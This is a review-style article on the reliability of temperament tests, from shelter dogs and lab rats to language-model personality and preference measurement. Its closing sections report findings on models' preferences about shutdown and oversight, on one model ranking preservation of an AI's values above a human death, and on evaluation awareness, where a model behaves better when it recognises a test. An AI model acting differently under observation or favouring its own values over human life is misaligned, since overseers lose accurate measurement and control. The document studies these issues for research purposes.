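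Such a rise can change the rats' ranking if some get used to the maze faster than others. Suppose one rat's time in the open arms rises steadily from 40 seconds on its first visit to 260 on its last, while another rat spends 100 seconds there every time. The first rat averages 150 seconds, so it looks bolder, although it was more cautious when the maze was new. Eight rats are too few to show how common such reversals are.

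The first trial may also measure something different from later ones. In *Factor analysis of open-field behavior in the rat*, Ossenkopp, Sorenson and Mazmanian (1994) found two patterns of behaviour in 26 rats over four sessions, which they called emotional reactivity and exploration. Emotional reactivity, which included defecation and slowness to enter the centre, was most prominent in the first session, and exploration was most prominent in the third and fourth. They point out that averaging the sessions loses this information. Tachibana's rats showed a similar difference between early and later days. Their ambulation on the first day correlated at only 0.14 with ambulation on the third, while the third and fourth days correlated at 0.57.

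Benzodiazepines, a common class of anti-anxiety drug, make rats venture into the open arms on a first visit to the plus-maze but have much less effect on later visits. Many researchers have therefore regarded repeated plus-maze trials as invalid. Varga and colleagues reply that sensitivity to one class of drug is too narrow a standard for a measure of lasting anxiety. Their isolation experiment supports this view, because the average of two plus-maze trials showed a difference that the first trial alone did not.

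The problem is also smaller in some tests than in others. In Varga and colleagues' rats and mice, time in the exposed area changed over the three trials in the plus-maze and the open field, but not in the light-dark test. However, repeating an identical test may be the wrong way to measure a trait such as fear of new places. In that case, each trial would need a new object or arena, just as the marmosets had a different toy and fruit in each session.

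## Do batteries predict how an animal behaves later, outside the test?

These studies retested most of their rodents and marmosets on the same tests or close variants. Predicting what an animal does later in ordinary life is a harder check. Much of the evidence comes from dogs, because shelters and military programmes test them for a practical purpose and can then find out how they behave. The decisions are serious, since some shelters kill dogs that do badly on the tests.

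### Eleven tests in fifteen minutes

In a survey summarised in Dog Welfare Project's *Improving Rehoming Success*, 97% of the dog rehoming organisations that responded assessed their dogs in some way. Formal evaluations are less common. *No better than flipping a coin* (Patronek and Bradley, 2016) cites an American survey of mostly small private organisations in which about a quarter used a formal evaluation, and 60% of those had designed their own.

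*Do Behaviour Assessments in a Shelter Predict the Behaviour of Dogs Post-Adoption?* (Clay, Paterson and colleagues, 2020) describes the evaluation at an RSPCA shelter in Queensland, Australia. Five days after a dog arrives, a handler takes it through eleven tests in about fifteen minutes while a second staff member scores the dog. They stroke the dog and hold its feet, startle it, offer it toys, and check whether it guards its food from a plastic hand on a pole. The dog also meets a stranger, a toddler-sized doll, a fake cat and another dog, and spends two minutes alone. Of 955 dogs, 772 passed, 133 went into a training programme and the shelter scheduled 50 for euthanasia.

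The eleven tests cover a wide range of situations, but all on one occasion and in one stressful place. The dogs that Clay and colleagues followed spent a median of about 55 days at the shelter, and the evaluation took fifteen minutes of that time.

Results also depend on when a dog is tested. Clay and colleagues cite research in which shelter dogs showed more aggression two weeks after admission than after one or two days. A shelter that tests later may therefore fail more dogs with the same pass mark.

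The setting may matter more. When staff left the dogs alone for two minutes, 51% showed behaviours linked to separation anxiety. Only about a fifth of owners who had left their new dog alone at home reported anything that concerned them. Part of that gap must come from owners and assessors applying different standards, since an owner may not be concerned by two minutes of whining.

### Why most failures can be false alarms

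Patronek and Bradley's main argument would apply even to a fairly accurate test. It depends on three quantities. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous dogs that fail the test, specificity is the share of safe dogs that pass it, and prevalence is the share of all tested dogs that are dangerous. The share of failing dogs that are truly dangerous is

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

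Suppose a shelter tests 1,000 dogs, of which 100 are dangerous, using a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80. 80 of the dangerous dogs and 180 of the 900 safe ones fail, so only 31% of the 260 dogs that fail are dangerous. If sensitivity and specificity both rise to 0.90, 90 dangerous dogs and 90 safe ones fail, and the share is still only 50%.

| Sensitivity and specificity | Prevalence 16% | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 1.3% |
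|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 43% | 31% | 5% |
| 0.90 | 63% | 50% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 78% | 68% | 20% |

The first and last prevalences come from Patronek and Bradley. They take 16% as a generous estimate of how many shelter dogs would bite, threaten to bite or growl in a worrying way at home, based on four surveys of owners and relinquished dogs. They estimate that 1.3% of American dogs inflict a bite in a given year for which someone seeks medical attention. Shelters usually remove obviously dangerous dogs at intake, which lowers the prevalence among the dogs left to test.

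Patronek and Bradley took their accuracy figures for the test from tools that predict crime in people. With the values for violent offending (sensitivity 0.92, specificity 0.36), 22% of the dogs that fail would be truly problematic. With the values for general offending (0.41 and 0.80), 28% would be. They also tried 0.85 for both sensitivity and specificity, which they considered wildly optimistic, and got 52%, the coin flip in their title.

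The comparison with a coin is misleading, though. If a shelter flipped a coin for each dog, 16% of the dogs it rejected would be problematic, the same as in the whole population. A test that raises this to 52%, more than three times as high, is informative. It is still a very poor basis for killing a dog, because almost half of the dogs that fail it would have been fine. If only 22% of the rejected dogs would be problematic, the test is close to useless.

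The borrowed figures are also open to challenge, because one study measured accuracy in dogs directly. Researchers gave the Socially Acceptable Behavior test, a Dutch battery of 16 outdoor subtests, to 330 privately owned dogs and compared the results with owners' reports covering at least a year. Counting any aggression as a failure gave a sensitivity of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.81, while a more lenient cutoff gave 0.67 and 0.95. Patronek and Bradley report these figures themselves, and at their own prevalence of 16%, 72% of the dogs that failed under the lenient cutoff would be correctly classified.

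That result is well above chance, but the test would probably do worse in a shelter. Some of the 330 dogs came from breeders and others from clients of behaviour consultants, and a mixture of ordinary dogs and known problem dogs is easier to sort than a typical shelter population. The dogs were also settled in homes, unlike shelter dogs. Even in this sample, the lenient cutoff missed a third of the dogs that were aggressive at home.

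Patronek, Bradley and Elizabeth Arps followed this argument in 2019 with a review of 17 published studies of evaluations used or intended for shelter dogs. According to the National Canine Research Council's summary, five of the studies checked whether different raters agreed, and three found acceptable agreement. Six checked whether dogs scored similarly when retested, and only two found any similarity. No study compared results between shelters. In one study, test results for biting matched behaviour at home for 81.8% of dogs, but agreement fell to 42% after correction for matches expected by chance.

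The reviewers also calculated what share of the dogs that failed were false positives. In the populations studied, which were mostly owned dogs, the share ranged from 11.8% to 53.7%, with a mean of 35.1%. At the lower prevalence they assumed for shelters, they estimated a range of 28.8% to 84%, with a mean of 63.8%. The shelter figures are projections that apply accuracy measured mainly in owned dogs to shelter dogs that those studies did not test.

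All three reviewers have ties to the National Canine Research Council, Patronek as a paid consultant and the other two as employees. The council campaigns against these tests and calls them "Unvalidated, unreliable, and unnecessary" in the title of its page about them. The affiliation hardly affects the base-rate arithmetic, which anyone can check, but it matters more for judgements such as what counts as acceptable reliability or a plausible prevalence. The review's recommendation was narrower than the council's title suggests. According to *In Short* (2019), a news column of the American Veterinary Medical Association, the review called for a moratorium on using evaluations "as the sole determinant of a dog's fate".

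### The case for testing

An earlier review was more favourable. Jones and Gosling (2005) pooled the available results on canine temperament tests and concluded that the results generally supported the tests' reliability and validity, though they called the findings preliminary. Their review covered canine temperament tests in general, whereas the 2019 review covered only shelter evaluations and focused on whether these could predict the behaviour of individual dogs. A test can correlate with later behaviour across a group of dogs and still be wrong about many of them.

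Defenders of batteries have their strongest evidence for friendliness and fear. Clay and colleagues surveyed the new owners of 123 dogs by telephone a month after adoption. Dogs that were friendly towards another dog in the evaluation had about four times the odds of responding playfully to unfamiliar dogs later (confidence interval 1.2 to 14). Fear and anxiety in the evaluation also predicted some later behaviours, but the evaluation did not predict thirteen other outcomes, including food guarding and separation problems. An earlier Australian study, *Evaluation of the predictive validity of the Behavioural Assessment for Re-homing K9's*, followed 74 adopted dogs and, according to Clay and colleagues, also found that only friendliness and fear predicted behaviour after adoption.

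These two studies provide little evidence about aggression, because shelters did not offer aggressive dogs for adoption. A correlation needs variation in both measurements, and there was almost no variation in the Queensland sample, where one dog out of 123 was aggressive towards the stranger. Selection also limits the evidence from other studies. In one that Patronek and Bradley describe, 40.9% of the dogs that passed a test lunged, growled, snarled, snapped or bit within 13 months of adoption. The shelter had killed all the dogs that failed, so nobody knows whether they would have done worse.

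Food guarding is an exception, because some shelters did rehome dogs that guarded their food. According to *The Impact of Excluding Food Guarding from a Standardized Behavioral Canine Assessment* (2018), earlier research had found that only half of the dogs that guarded food in an assessment did so at home. The researchers had nine shelters drop the food-guarding test for two months. Clay and colleagues report that injuries to staff, volunteers and adopters were rare and did not change when the test was dropped. For this item, the test seems to have kept some dogs from being adopted without making anyone safer.

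Paterson, Phillips and colleagues (2020), in *In defense of canine behavioral assessments in shelters*, accept that the tests predict problem behaviour poorly. They argue for using them alongside the previous owner's account and staff observations to match dogs with suitable adopters and find dogs that need training. They have an interest in the tests too, since Mandy Paterson works for RSPCA Queensland, which runs the shelter in Clay and colleagues' study, and Clay and all four co-authors of that study also wrote the defence. But a wrong result does less harm in matching dogs with adopters than in deciding which dogs to kill. A dog wrongly labelled shy may go to a quieter home than it needed.

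In response to Patronek and Bradley, Sheila D'Arpino, the director of research at Maddie's Fund, took a middle position (Maddie's Fund, 2016). She argued that shelters should put friendly dogs up for adoption immediately and spend their resources on the dogs they are unsure about. The base-rate formula supports focusing tests on the doubtful dogs. If 40% of them are dangerous, 73% of those that fail a test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.80 will be dangerous, compared with 31% if only 10% of the tested dogs are dangerous.

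### How much would more testing help?

Averaging makes a score more reliable, so it should reduce false alarms. Suppose that aggressive tendency follows a bell curve, that the most aggressive tenth of dogs are dangerous, and that the shelter rejects the tenth with the highest scores. With a reliability of 0.37, about 40% of the rejected dogs would be dangerous. Seven comparable trials on separate days would raise the reliability to 0.80 and this share to about 68%. At a reliability of 0.90, the share would be about 78%, so more than a fifth of the rejections would still be false alarms.

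This calculation assumes that the test measures the tendency that matters at home. If a dog's lasting tendency in the shelter correlates at only 0.6 with its tendency at home, a single trial identifies about 25% correctly, and even a perfectly reliable shelter score identifies only about 39%. Testing on more days in the same kennels would bring the share identified correctly closer to 39%, but could not raise it further.

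A shelter also has to decide how to combine its subtests. Many shelters fail a dog for one bad response, so each extra subtest gives a safe dog another chance to fail. Suppose each of seven subtests catches 30% of dangerous dogs and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones, and that their errors are independent. Failing a dog for any one bad response catches 92% of the dangerous dogs but also rejects 30% of the safe ones. If 10% of the dogs tested are dangerous, only a quarter of the rejected dogs are dangerous. Requiring two bad responses raises that share to 63%, but then a third of the dangerous dogs pass.

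But a safe dog that is terrified on the day of the test may fail three subtests, so requiring two failures protects it less than the calculation implies. The rule works better if the second failure has to happen on another day or in another place. ASPCA's *Position Statement on Shelter Dog Behavior Assessments* similarly recommends that shelters count aggression only if they also see it in another environment, unless it is egregious, such as an injurious bite without warning.

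Averaging the subtests would be worse than either rule for finding a dog that bites rarely. A dog that scores 1 on six items and 5, for trying to bite, on the seventh averages about 1.6. A dog that is slightly uneasy throughout and scores 2 on every item averages 2.0, so it looks more dangerous than the first. The average is reasonable for measuring general friendliness or fearfulness, where no single response matters much, but the worst response may matter more than the typical one when predicting a bite.

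Rare behaviour is also easy to miss. A dog that bites at one provocation in fifty has an 87% chance of getting through seven subtests without biting, and a shelter would need about 149 provocations for a 95% chance of seeing a bite. Nobody would put a dog through that, and the provocations would themselves change how the dog behaves. Rare failures in language models are likewise easy to miss in a small number of tests.

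### Dogs selected for work

Studies of military dogs avoid some of these problems, because handlers test the dogs repeatedly and later record whether they qualify. *Personality and performance in military working dogs* (Sinn, Gosling and Hilliard, 2010) evaluated a 15-item test that the US Department of Defense had used to choose dogs for training. Each dog took the test three times before starting training in patrol work, detecting substances by smell, or both.

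Raters agreed well, with an average reliability of 0.77, though it was below 0.40 for some items at some test periods. Most single items had a retest correlation above 0.50 over shorter intervals but below 0.40 over longer ones. Sinn and colleagues then grouped the items statistically into four aggregate traits, which they called object focus, sharpness, human focus and search focus. The aggregates showed the same decline over longer intervals. This is what we would expect if much of the instability came from changes in the dogs between sessions.

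Early test behaviour did not predict which dogs qualified, but scores from the final test period predicted success in patrol work and dual certification. Two aggregate traits and three single items were useful predictors, and a one-point increase on one of them multiplied the odds of success by between 1.7 and 2.8. That would raise a dog's chance of qualifying from 50% to between 63% and 74%. However, the behavioural scores reduced overall prediction error by only 2% to 7%, and they did not help predict success in odour detection.

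Sinn and colleagues could include only the dogs that completed all three test periods, after trainers had already rejected others for behavioural or medical reasons. Such selection can weaken a correlation. For example, if a score correlates at 0.40 with success among all candidates, but only the better-scoring half goes on to train, the correlation in that half is about 0.25. The test may therefore have been more useful for rejecting bad candidates than these results suggest, which is the opposite of what shelters need from a test of aggression.

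Lazarowski, Rogers and colleagues (2021) report better results for detection dogs in *Validation of a Behavior Test for Predicting Puppies' Suitability as Detection Dogs*. Observers agreed closely, the scores matched questionnaires that the trainers filled in, and performance as early as three months of age predicted which puppies the programme later selected. But the people who select the dogs may look for the same behaviour that scores well on the test, and a selected dog may not go on to find explosives reliably for years.

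Working-dog tests have an advantage over shelter tests because they can closely resemble the job, but the evidence for them is still thin. *A Systematic Review of the Reliability and Validity of Behavioural Tests* (Brady, Cracknell and colleagues, 2018) found only 16 papers that met its criteria, and they used so many different tests that the review had to group them before comparing them. It also notes that many working dogs still have to leave service, which casts doubt on the tests that selected them.

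### People who have watched the animal for weeks

A keeper or kennel worker who has known an animal for months has seen it hungry, tired, startled and at ease. If that person rates the animal as bold, they are informally pooling what they saw on hundreds of occasions and in many situations. The rating requires no extra trials and doesn't get the animal used to a test.

*Evaluating animal personalities* (Carter, Marshall and colleagues, 2011) compared such ratings with an experiment on 58 wild baboons in Namibia. Seven observers had followed the troops for three to six months, for at least twelve hours a day on about three days in five. At least four of them rated each baboon on a scale from −2 (shy) to 2 (bold). The observers did not discuss their ratings, and none of them saw the experiment.

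For the experiment, the researchers left an unfamiliar food, such as a hard-boiled egg dyed red or green, where a baboon would find it while foraging alone. They filmed how soon the animal approached the food and how long it inspected and handled it. The measures fell into two groups, one mostly reflecting how long the baboon engaged with the food and the other how quickly it approached.

The observers' ratings had a reliability of 0.80 and correlated at 0.56 with the engagement score (95% confidence interval about 0.35 to 0.71, 58 animals). If the experiment had a repeatability of 0.37, the average for animal behaviour, then even two measures of the same trait would be expected to correlate at only about 0.54, so the ratings and the experiment agreed about as well as their noise allowed. By contrast, the damselfish emergence test showed no relation to behaviour in the home tank.

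But the ratings were not significantly related to how quickly the baboons approached the food, although this is one of the most common measures of boldness. Carter and colleagues suggest that the observers' idea of boldness was closer to willingness to engage. A rating averages over many situations, but the rater decides what to average, and different raters may share an unstated idea of the trait.

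Jana Uher and Jens Asendorpf had found the same correlation, 0.56, between ratings and experimental scores in a 2008 study of captive great apes, which Carter and colleagues describe. The study covered only 20 animals, five each of bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans, so the confidence interval is wide, about 0.16 to 0.80, and the match with the baboons is partly luck. Uher and Asendorpf suggested that ratings based on adjectives might not be the most accurate way to predict the apes' behavior. Results for other species were less consistent. In black rhinoceroses, 12 of 48 correlations between rated traits and experimental responses were significant, as were 22 of 75 in cheetahs. Chance alone would produce far fewer, but most pairs showed no clear relation.

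Ratings also bring errors that more observation does not remove. The ASPCA warns that shelter staff and volunteers are often reluctant to report problems because they don't want to get a dog into trouble, and that people without training can miss subtle aggression. If everyone at the shelter likes a dog, averaging five opinions preserves their shared bias while making the rating look more reliable. The baboon observers had no stake in the outcome and kept their ratings to themselves, which kennel staff rarely do.

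Recording specific behaviour every day still covers many occasions but relies less on overall impressions. The largest attempt with shelter dogs, the 2021 preprint *Predicting individual shelter dog behaviour after adoption using longitudinal behavioural assessment*, compared more than 28,000 shelter observations of 241 dogs in eight contexts (around 116 per dog) with telephone reports from the adopters. Within the same kind of context, behaviour in the shelter correlated at 0.38 with behaviour after adoption (95% interval 0.20 to 0.55).

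The researchers call this reasonably accurate. The correlation of 0.38 is somewhat higher than the average of 0.27 between different tests of the same trait in the dog meta-analysis, though its interval includes 0.27. It is still modest for judging individual dogs, since it ranks two dogs correctly only about 62% of the time. If staff picked out the most worrying tenth of dogs, only about a quarter of them would be in the most worrying tenth at home.

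Noise in the shelter records probably explains little of the gap, because each dog was observed more than a hundred times and the statistical model allowed for measurement error. The dogs had moved from a kennel with rotating staff to a house with one family, and this evidently changed how some of them ranked against the others. Longer observation in the kennels would not help much with that, but a stay in a foster home might, because it changes the setting before anyone makes a final decision. The ASPCA thinks such a stay may be the most accurate guide to how a dog will behave once adopted, but acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether any one source of information predicts better than the others.

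## How much do a language model's apparent traits change from one scenario to the next?

Watching a dog for longer in its kennel does not show how it will behave in a home. Researchers face the same problem when they call a language model agreeable or honest based on its answers to one kind of prompt. They can easily repeat the prompt thousands of times, but the repeats only show how the model responds to that prompt.

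### From animals to models

Most of the terms for animal tests carry over to models.

| Term | Rat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | One visit to the open field | One response to one prompt |
| Occasion | The day of the visit | One conversation, including whatever came earlier in it |
| Situation | Open field, raised maze or light-dark box | A scenario, such as a complaint from a customer or a request for medical advice |
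| Minor change to the test | A floor of a different colour | Different wording, or the same questions in another order |
| Individual | The rat | A model version, or a version with a particular system prompt or persona |

A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation, and a persona is a character the model is told to play.

Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable word, and repeated trials are nearly identical.

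If a model keeps no memory between conversations, repeated trials in new conversations need not habituate it the way they habituate rats to the plus-maze. Its condition also doesn't vary from day to day, as an animal's might after poor sleep, so repeating one prompt in new conversations only averages out the random choice of words. If the developer releases a new version under the same product name, it may behave differently, so it is safer to treat it as a new individual.

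It is less obvious what counts as the individual when the subject is a language model. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, cites a distinction between the model, a single running instance of it, and a persona, and warns that a test may fail to tell them apart. For example, *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) reports that when GPT-5-mini answered 15 survey questions in the role of many different people, its answers had an average repeatability of 0.825. The individuals in that calculation are the personas, so the result shows that GPT-5-mini keeps its characters apart but not whether it has a trait of its own.

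Measuring differences between models requires many models, but most studies use between five and twenty. Several often come from one company and share much of their training, so, like Tachibana's littermates, they are not independent samples.

### Questionnaires, wording and history

Many researchers assess a model's personality with questionnaires written for people. The model reads a statement such as "Tends to find fault with others" and rates its agreement from 1 to 5. For *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Gregory Serapio-García and colleagues gave 18 models two personality questionnaires and 11 related tests, then checked the scores for reliability and validity. A peer-reviewed version later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* presents the work as the first scientifically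 validated personality test for chatbots.

The researchers used structured prompts to test how well models could emulate human personalities. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scores were about as reliable as human ones only with specific prompts. If so, the reliability is a property of the model and the prompt together.

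Tosato and colleagues gave more than twenty open models two questionnaires, one on the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and one on darker traits such as narcissism. They put the 71 questions in 250 different orders, and separately wrote 100 paraphrases of each question. They set the temperature to zero in most experiments, so almost all the variation in the answers came from these changes and not from random sampling.

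Answers to the same question had a standard deviation above 0.3 points on the five-point scale, even in models with more than 400 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models' answers varied less than smaller models' but were also more extreme, such as very high agreeableness. Answers near the end of the scale have less room to vary, and Tosato and colleagues acknowledge that this may explain some of the apparent stability.

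The standard deviation of 0.3 is for the answer to a single question, while a Big Five score is the average of answers to about nine questions. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of that average would be about 0.1. They may not be independent, because reordering the questions changes the answers when the earlier questions and answers remain in the conversation, but not when they are removed. When they remain, an unusual early answer can affect many later ones.

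The standard deviation also doesn't show how well the questionnaire ranks models, because that depends partly on how much the models differ from one another. If the models' long-run average answers to a question also had a standard deviation of 0.3, the repeatability of one answer would be 0.5. If that standard deviation were 0.6, the repeatability would be 0.8. Large models that all describe themselves as kind and calm are hard to rank even when each one answers consistently.

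When Tosato and colleagues kept earlier questions in the conversation, the 19 models below 50 billion parameters became more variable, while the four larger ones became more consistent. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues tested seven models and found that conversation history made responses more consistent. They attribute this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from the text it is given. A model that follows its own earlier answers looks consistent, but those answers are not independent measurements of a trait, just as a dog's results on seven subtests in one afternoon are not.

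Tosato and colleagues found that answers mostly became more variable when a model reasoned before answering, apparently because it produced different justifications on different runs. Rewriting the questions to suit a language model did not significantly change the variability.

Other studies find that repeated scores are very stable when the prompt stays the same. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients from published cases and answered a clinical questionnaire in 50 separate conversations. For five of six models, the scores varied by only 2% to 4% of their average, although they were higher than the real patients' scores. When a single conversation instead continued through nine neutral exchanges, scores rose in four of five models, a drift that testing only in new conversations would have missed.

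*PTCBENCH* (2026) similarly reports that trait scores varied very little over five trials under neutral conditions but shifted when the prompt placed the model in a particular location or described a life event. The shifts were largest in agents, systems that use a model to carry out multi-step tasks. In one agent system, conscientiousness dropped by nearly 20 points in several locations, compared with about 4 to 6 points in another system. A researcher who had only repeated the neutral questionnaire would have called both systems stable.

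### Do questionnaire scores predict behaviour?

In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), Han, Kocielnik and colleagues gave 12 models questionnaires on the Big Five traits and self-regulation, then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in tasks adapted from psychology. In a test of risk-taking, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. In a test of sycophancy, or undue agreement with the user, it judged a moral dilemma, then was given it again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured social bias and how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

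About 24% of the associations between questionnaire traits and tasks were statistically significant, well above the roughly 5% expected by chance. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the same direction as in people, and chance would give 50%. The largest models did somewhat better. Associations, significant or not, matched human patterns 64% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68% for GPT-4o and 82% for the largest Qwen model, the only one clearly above chance.

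The part of this analysis that fits each model separately is a weak test of traits, because one model's scores vary only with the prompt, the temperature and random sampling. It tests whether a model is more sycophantic under the conditions in which it scores as more agreeable, which is closer to a question about states. Whether the more agreeable *models* are more sycophantic is a separate question, and 12 models are too few to answer it well.

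Han and colleagues' persona experiment is more convincing because they changed the questionnaire scores deliberately. They instructed models to be agreeable, then checked which measurements predicted whether a model had received that instruction. When a model's agreeableness score on the questionnaire was one standard deviation higher, the odds that it had received the agreeable persona were at least 36 times as high. The same increase in sycophancy raised the odds by a factor of 1.4 at most, and in some versions did not raise them at all. A persona for self-regulation likewise changed the questionnaire scores but not risk-taking.

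If questionnaire scores change this much while behaviour hardly changes, the questionnaire is a poor measure of that behaviour. However, the researchers used only one task for each persona. A warm, polite model might stick to its verdict on a moral dilemma but still praise a user's bad poem, so a battery of sycophancy tests could give a different result.

A model's self-reports can also stay stable within a conversation while observers' ratings of it change. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models with strongly marked personas gave almost the same self-reports at the 18th turn as at the 6th. Over the same turns, observers' ratings of how strongly the models expressed those personas fell by 2.7 to 4 points, depending on the prompt format.

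### One trait in many scenarios

Scenarios avoid the problem of self-report because researchers can score what the model does. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, had models write more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two reasonable values. In one, a user about to address their company's board asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded, and a grader model scored how strongly each response favoured each value, from 0 to 6.

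The models' responses diverged widely in more than 70,000 scenarios. Models from different companies differed clearly on most values. Claude models consistently put ethical responsibility first, Gemini emphasized emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency. The pattern was mixed for other values, including business effectiveness and social equity.

These differences are evidence of average tendencies that persist across many kinds of requests, and no questionnaire provides such evidence. They don't imply that a model behaves consistently from one scenario to the next. Even if scores on any two scenarios correlated at only 0.01, the average over 1,000 scenarios would have a reliability of 0.91 under the Spearman–Brown formula. Claude 4 Opus, one of the twelve models compared, was also the grader, so any preference it has for particular styles of answer would affect the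 scores in every scenario.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave models the same choices but changed the task around them. Five models compared 15 countries on questions such as which has "better vibes" or is more democratic, either with no task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task produced a significant difference in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Paraphrasing produced one in 3 of 30 (10%) and changing the temperature in 8 of 150 (5%), which is about the rate of false alarms expected if temperature had no effect.

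The share of significant results depends partly on how many responses the researchers collected and how noisy those responses were, so it is not an effect size. Still, the contrast suggests that the common practice of checking only with paraphrases misses an important source of variation.

Some shifts were common to all five models, which ranked countries of the Global South relatively higher when writing a video script and those of the Global North relatively higher when there was no task. A shift of equal size in every model doesn't change how the models rank against each other, but it still undermines a claim about any one model's bias, because the size of the bias depends on the task. Trhlik and colleagues also point out that a bare question is itself a context. In a second experiment on preferences, it was among the most unusual of the five contexts.

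That experiment used 50 outcomes, ranging from saving a life to receiving a dollar. Their overall ranking was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but much of that stability came from easy comparisons. For example, preventing a nuclear war will rank above a small sum of money in almost any context. Closer comparisons changed more. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a school essay, it ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so in two regions when it wrote a video script, and in no regions in the other contexts.

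The most direct evidence on personality traits comes from a smaller, exploratory part of the same study. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts on 100 topics in the five contexts. The researchers scored the texts for the Big Five and six emotions, then ranked the models on each trait within each context. Agreement among the rankings averaged 0.66 on Kendall's W, a scale from 0 to 1. With five contexts, this corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.58 between the rankings in any two of them, so two models would keep their order from one context to another roughly 70% of the time.

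A correlation of 0.58 is far above the 0.13 that Mischel and Peake found between students' averaged behaviours. But all five contexts involved writing a short text, so they were more alike than tidying a room and attending a class. The models also differed very little, with a median difference of 0.3 percentage points from the baseline, so their ranking could be fairly stable and still have few practical consequences.

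Some researchers do not regard variation between contexts as a fault. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) compares it to the flexibility of human personality, and *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) finds that questions on the same topic produce similar activity inside a model, which is roughly what an if-then pattern would require. But the resemblance to people is limited. In a study of Reddit users described in *Personas Are Not People* (2026), 72% to 74% of the variance in expressed traits was within individuals, and models playing personas failed to reproduce the changes that came with context.

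### How much of the variance belongs to the model?

Few studies split the variance in a model's apparent traits by source. Researchers have applied generalizability theory to language models for other purposes. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) uses it to measure how consistently models recommend brands. Other studies use it to measure how reliably models mark essays, with the model as the rater rather than the individual under study.

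Hung's study of preferences comes closest. He asked eight models about 15 outcomes, including shutdown, human oversight and the loss of memory between conversations. He used five question formats, such as choosing between two outcomes or giving an exchange rate between them, and repeated each question five times. The balanced analysis covered only five models because the other three, including Claude Opus 4.8, gave too many unusable answers.

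Of the variance in preferences between those five models, 87.6% depended on the question format and 12.4% was common to all formats. The format-specific part was about seven times as large as the general part. In Mischel and Peake's students, the behaviour-specific part was about four times as large as the general part.

Measuring a model's preferences over the 15 outcomes with one format, asked once, gave a reliability of 0.051. Using five formats, asked five times each, gave 0.348. Doubling the repeats to ten would raise this only to 0.378, while doubling the formats to ten would raise it to 0.516. Hung's variances also imply that the reliability from a single format could never exceed about 0.12, however often it was repeated.

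The 87.6% estimate is probably somewhat too high. When Hung simulated data in which the format had no effect, the same method still attributed 28% of the variance to it on average. The study also tested only five models, and a single author carried it out during a short research sprint. Two of the formats were almost duplicates, with a correlation of 0.99, and a third correlated negatively with both, which may reflect a scoring error.

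Before splitting the variance, Hung also put each model's scores in each format on a common scale. This removed any general tendency to accept or resist everything, so his results are about which outcomes a model prefers and can't show whether one model is more compliant overall than another.

Some preferences were much more consistent than the average. Attitudes to human oversight had a reliability of 0.894 over the five formats and five repeats. Calculated from Hung's variances, the reliability of a single answer in a single format would be about 0.36, almost the same as the average repeatability of animal behaviour. On the deletion of a model's weights (its stored parameters), models showed no measurable difference that held across formats.

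*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), running each with four kinds of scaffold (the software that surrounds a model and organizes its work), and split the variance in safety scores by source. The interaction between model and benchmark accounted for 58.8% of the variance, so a model that did well on one benchmark often did relatively badly on another. The estimated reliability of the overall ranking was 0.251, but the 95% confidence interval, from 0 to 0.879, was too wide to show whether the ranking was reliable.

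The value could be low even if the models behave consistently, because the benchmarks may measure unrelated traits. One of them measures sycophancy, which may have little to do with a model's other safety problems. If so, a single safety score would resemble the average of a timidity test and a grip-strength test.

Neither study tests many models on one behavioural trait, such as honesty under pressure, in varied scenarios, with several wordings of each scenario and repeated responses to each wording. Such a design could separate a model's general honesty from its reaction to particular scenarios. It would be far easier to run than the equivalent experiment with rats, because models don't habituate between conversations.

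### When a model recognizes a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can bias every scenario in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove a shared bias. Suppose a model answers honestly in 98% of the scenarios it recognizes as tests and in 90% of real conversations. If it recognizes 60% of the test scenarios and treats the rest as real, its average will be about 94.8%. With 100 scenarios, the margin of error is about 4 points either way. With 10,000 of the same kind, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points, but the estimate stays near 94.8%, almost 5 points above the rate in real conversations.

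A model may respond differently to an exam-like prompt than to a real request simply because the situation is different, as a rat may behave differently in a bare arena. The model need not be trying to deceive anyone. If the effect differs between models, it also counts as a stable difference between them and makes the scores look more reliable.

Researchers measure in several ways whether a model can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) uses 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asks a model to say which kind each one is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looks for the distinction in a model's internal activity, using a simple statistical classifier. Given a random test prompt and a random real one, the classifier rated the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time in all six models examined, where chance is 50%. The classifier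 might partly be detecting style, since test questions tend to be tidier than real ones.

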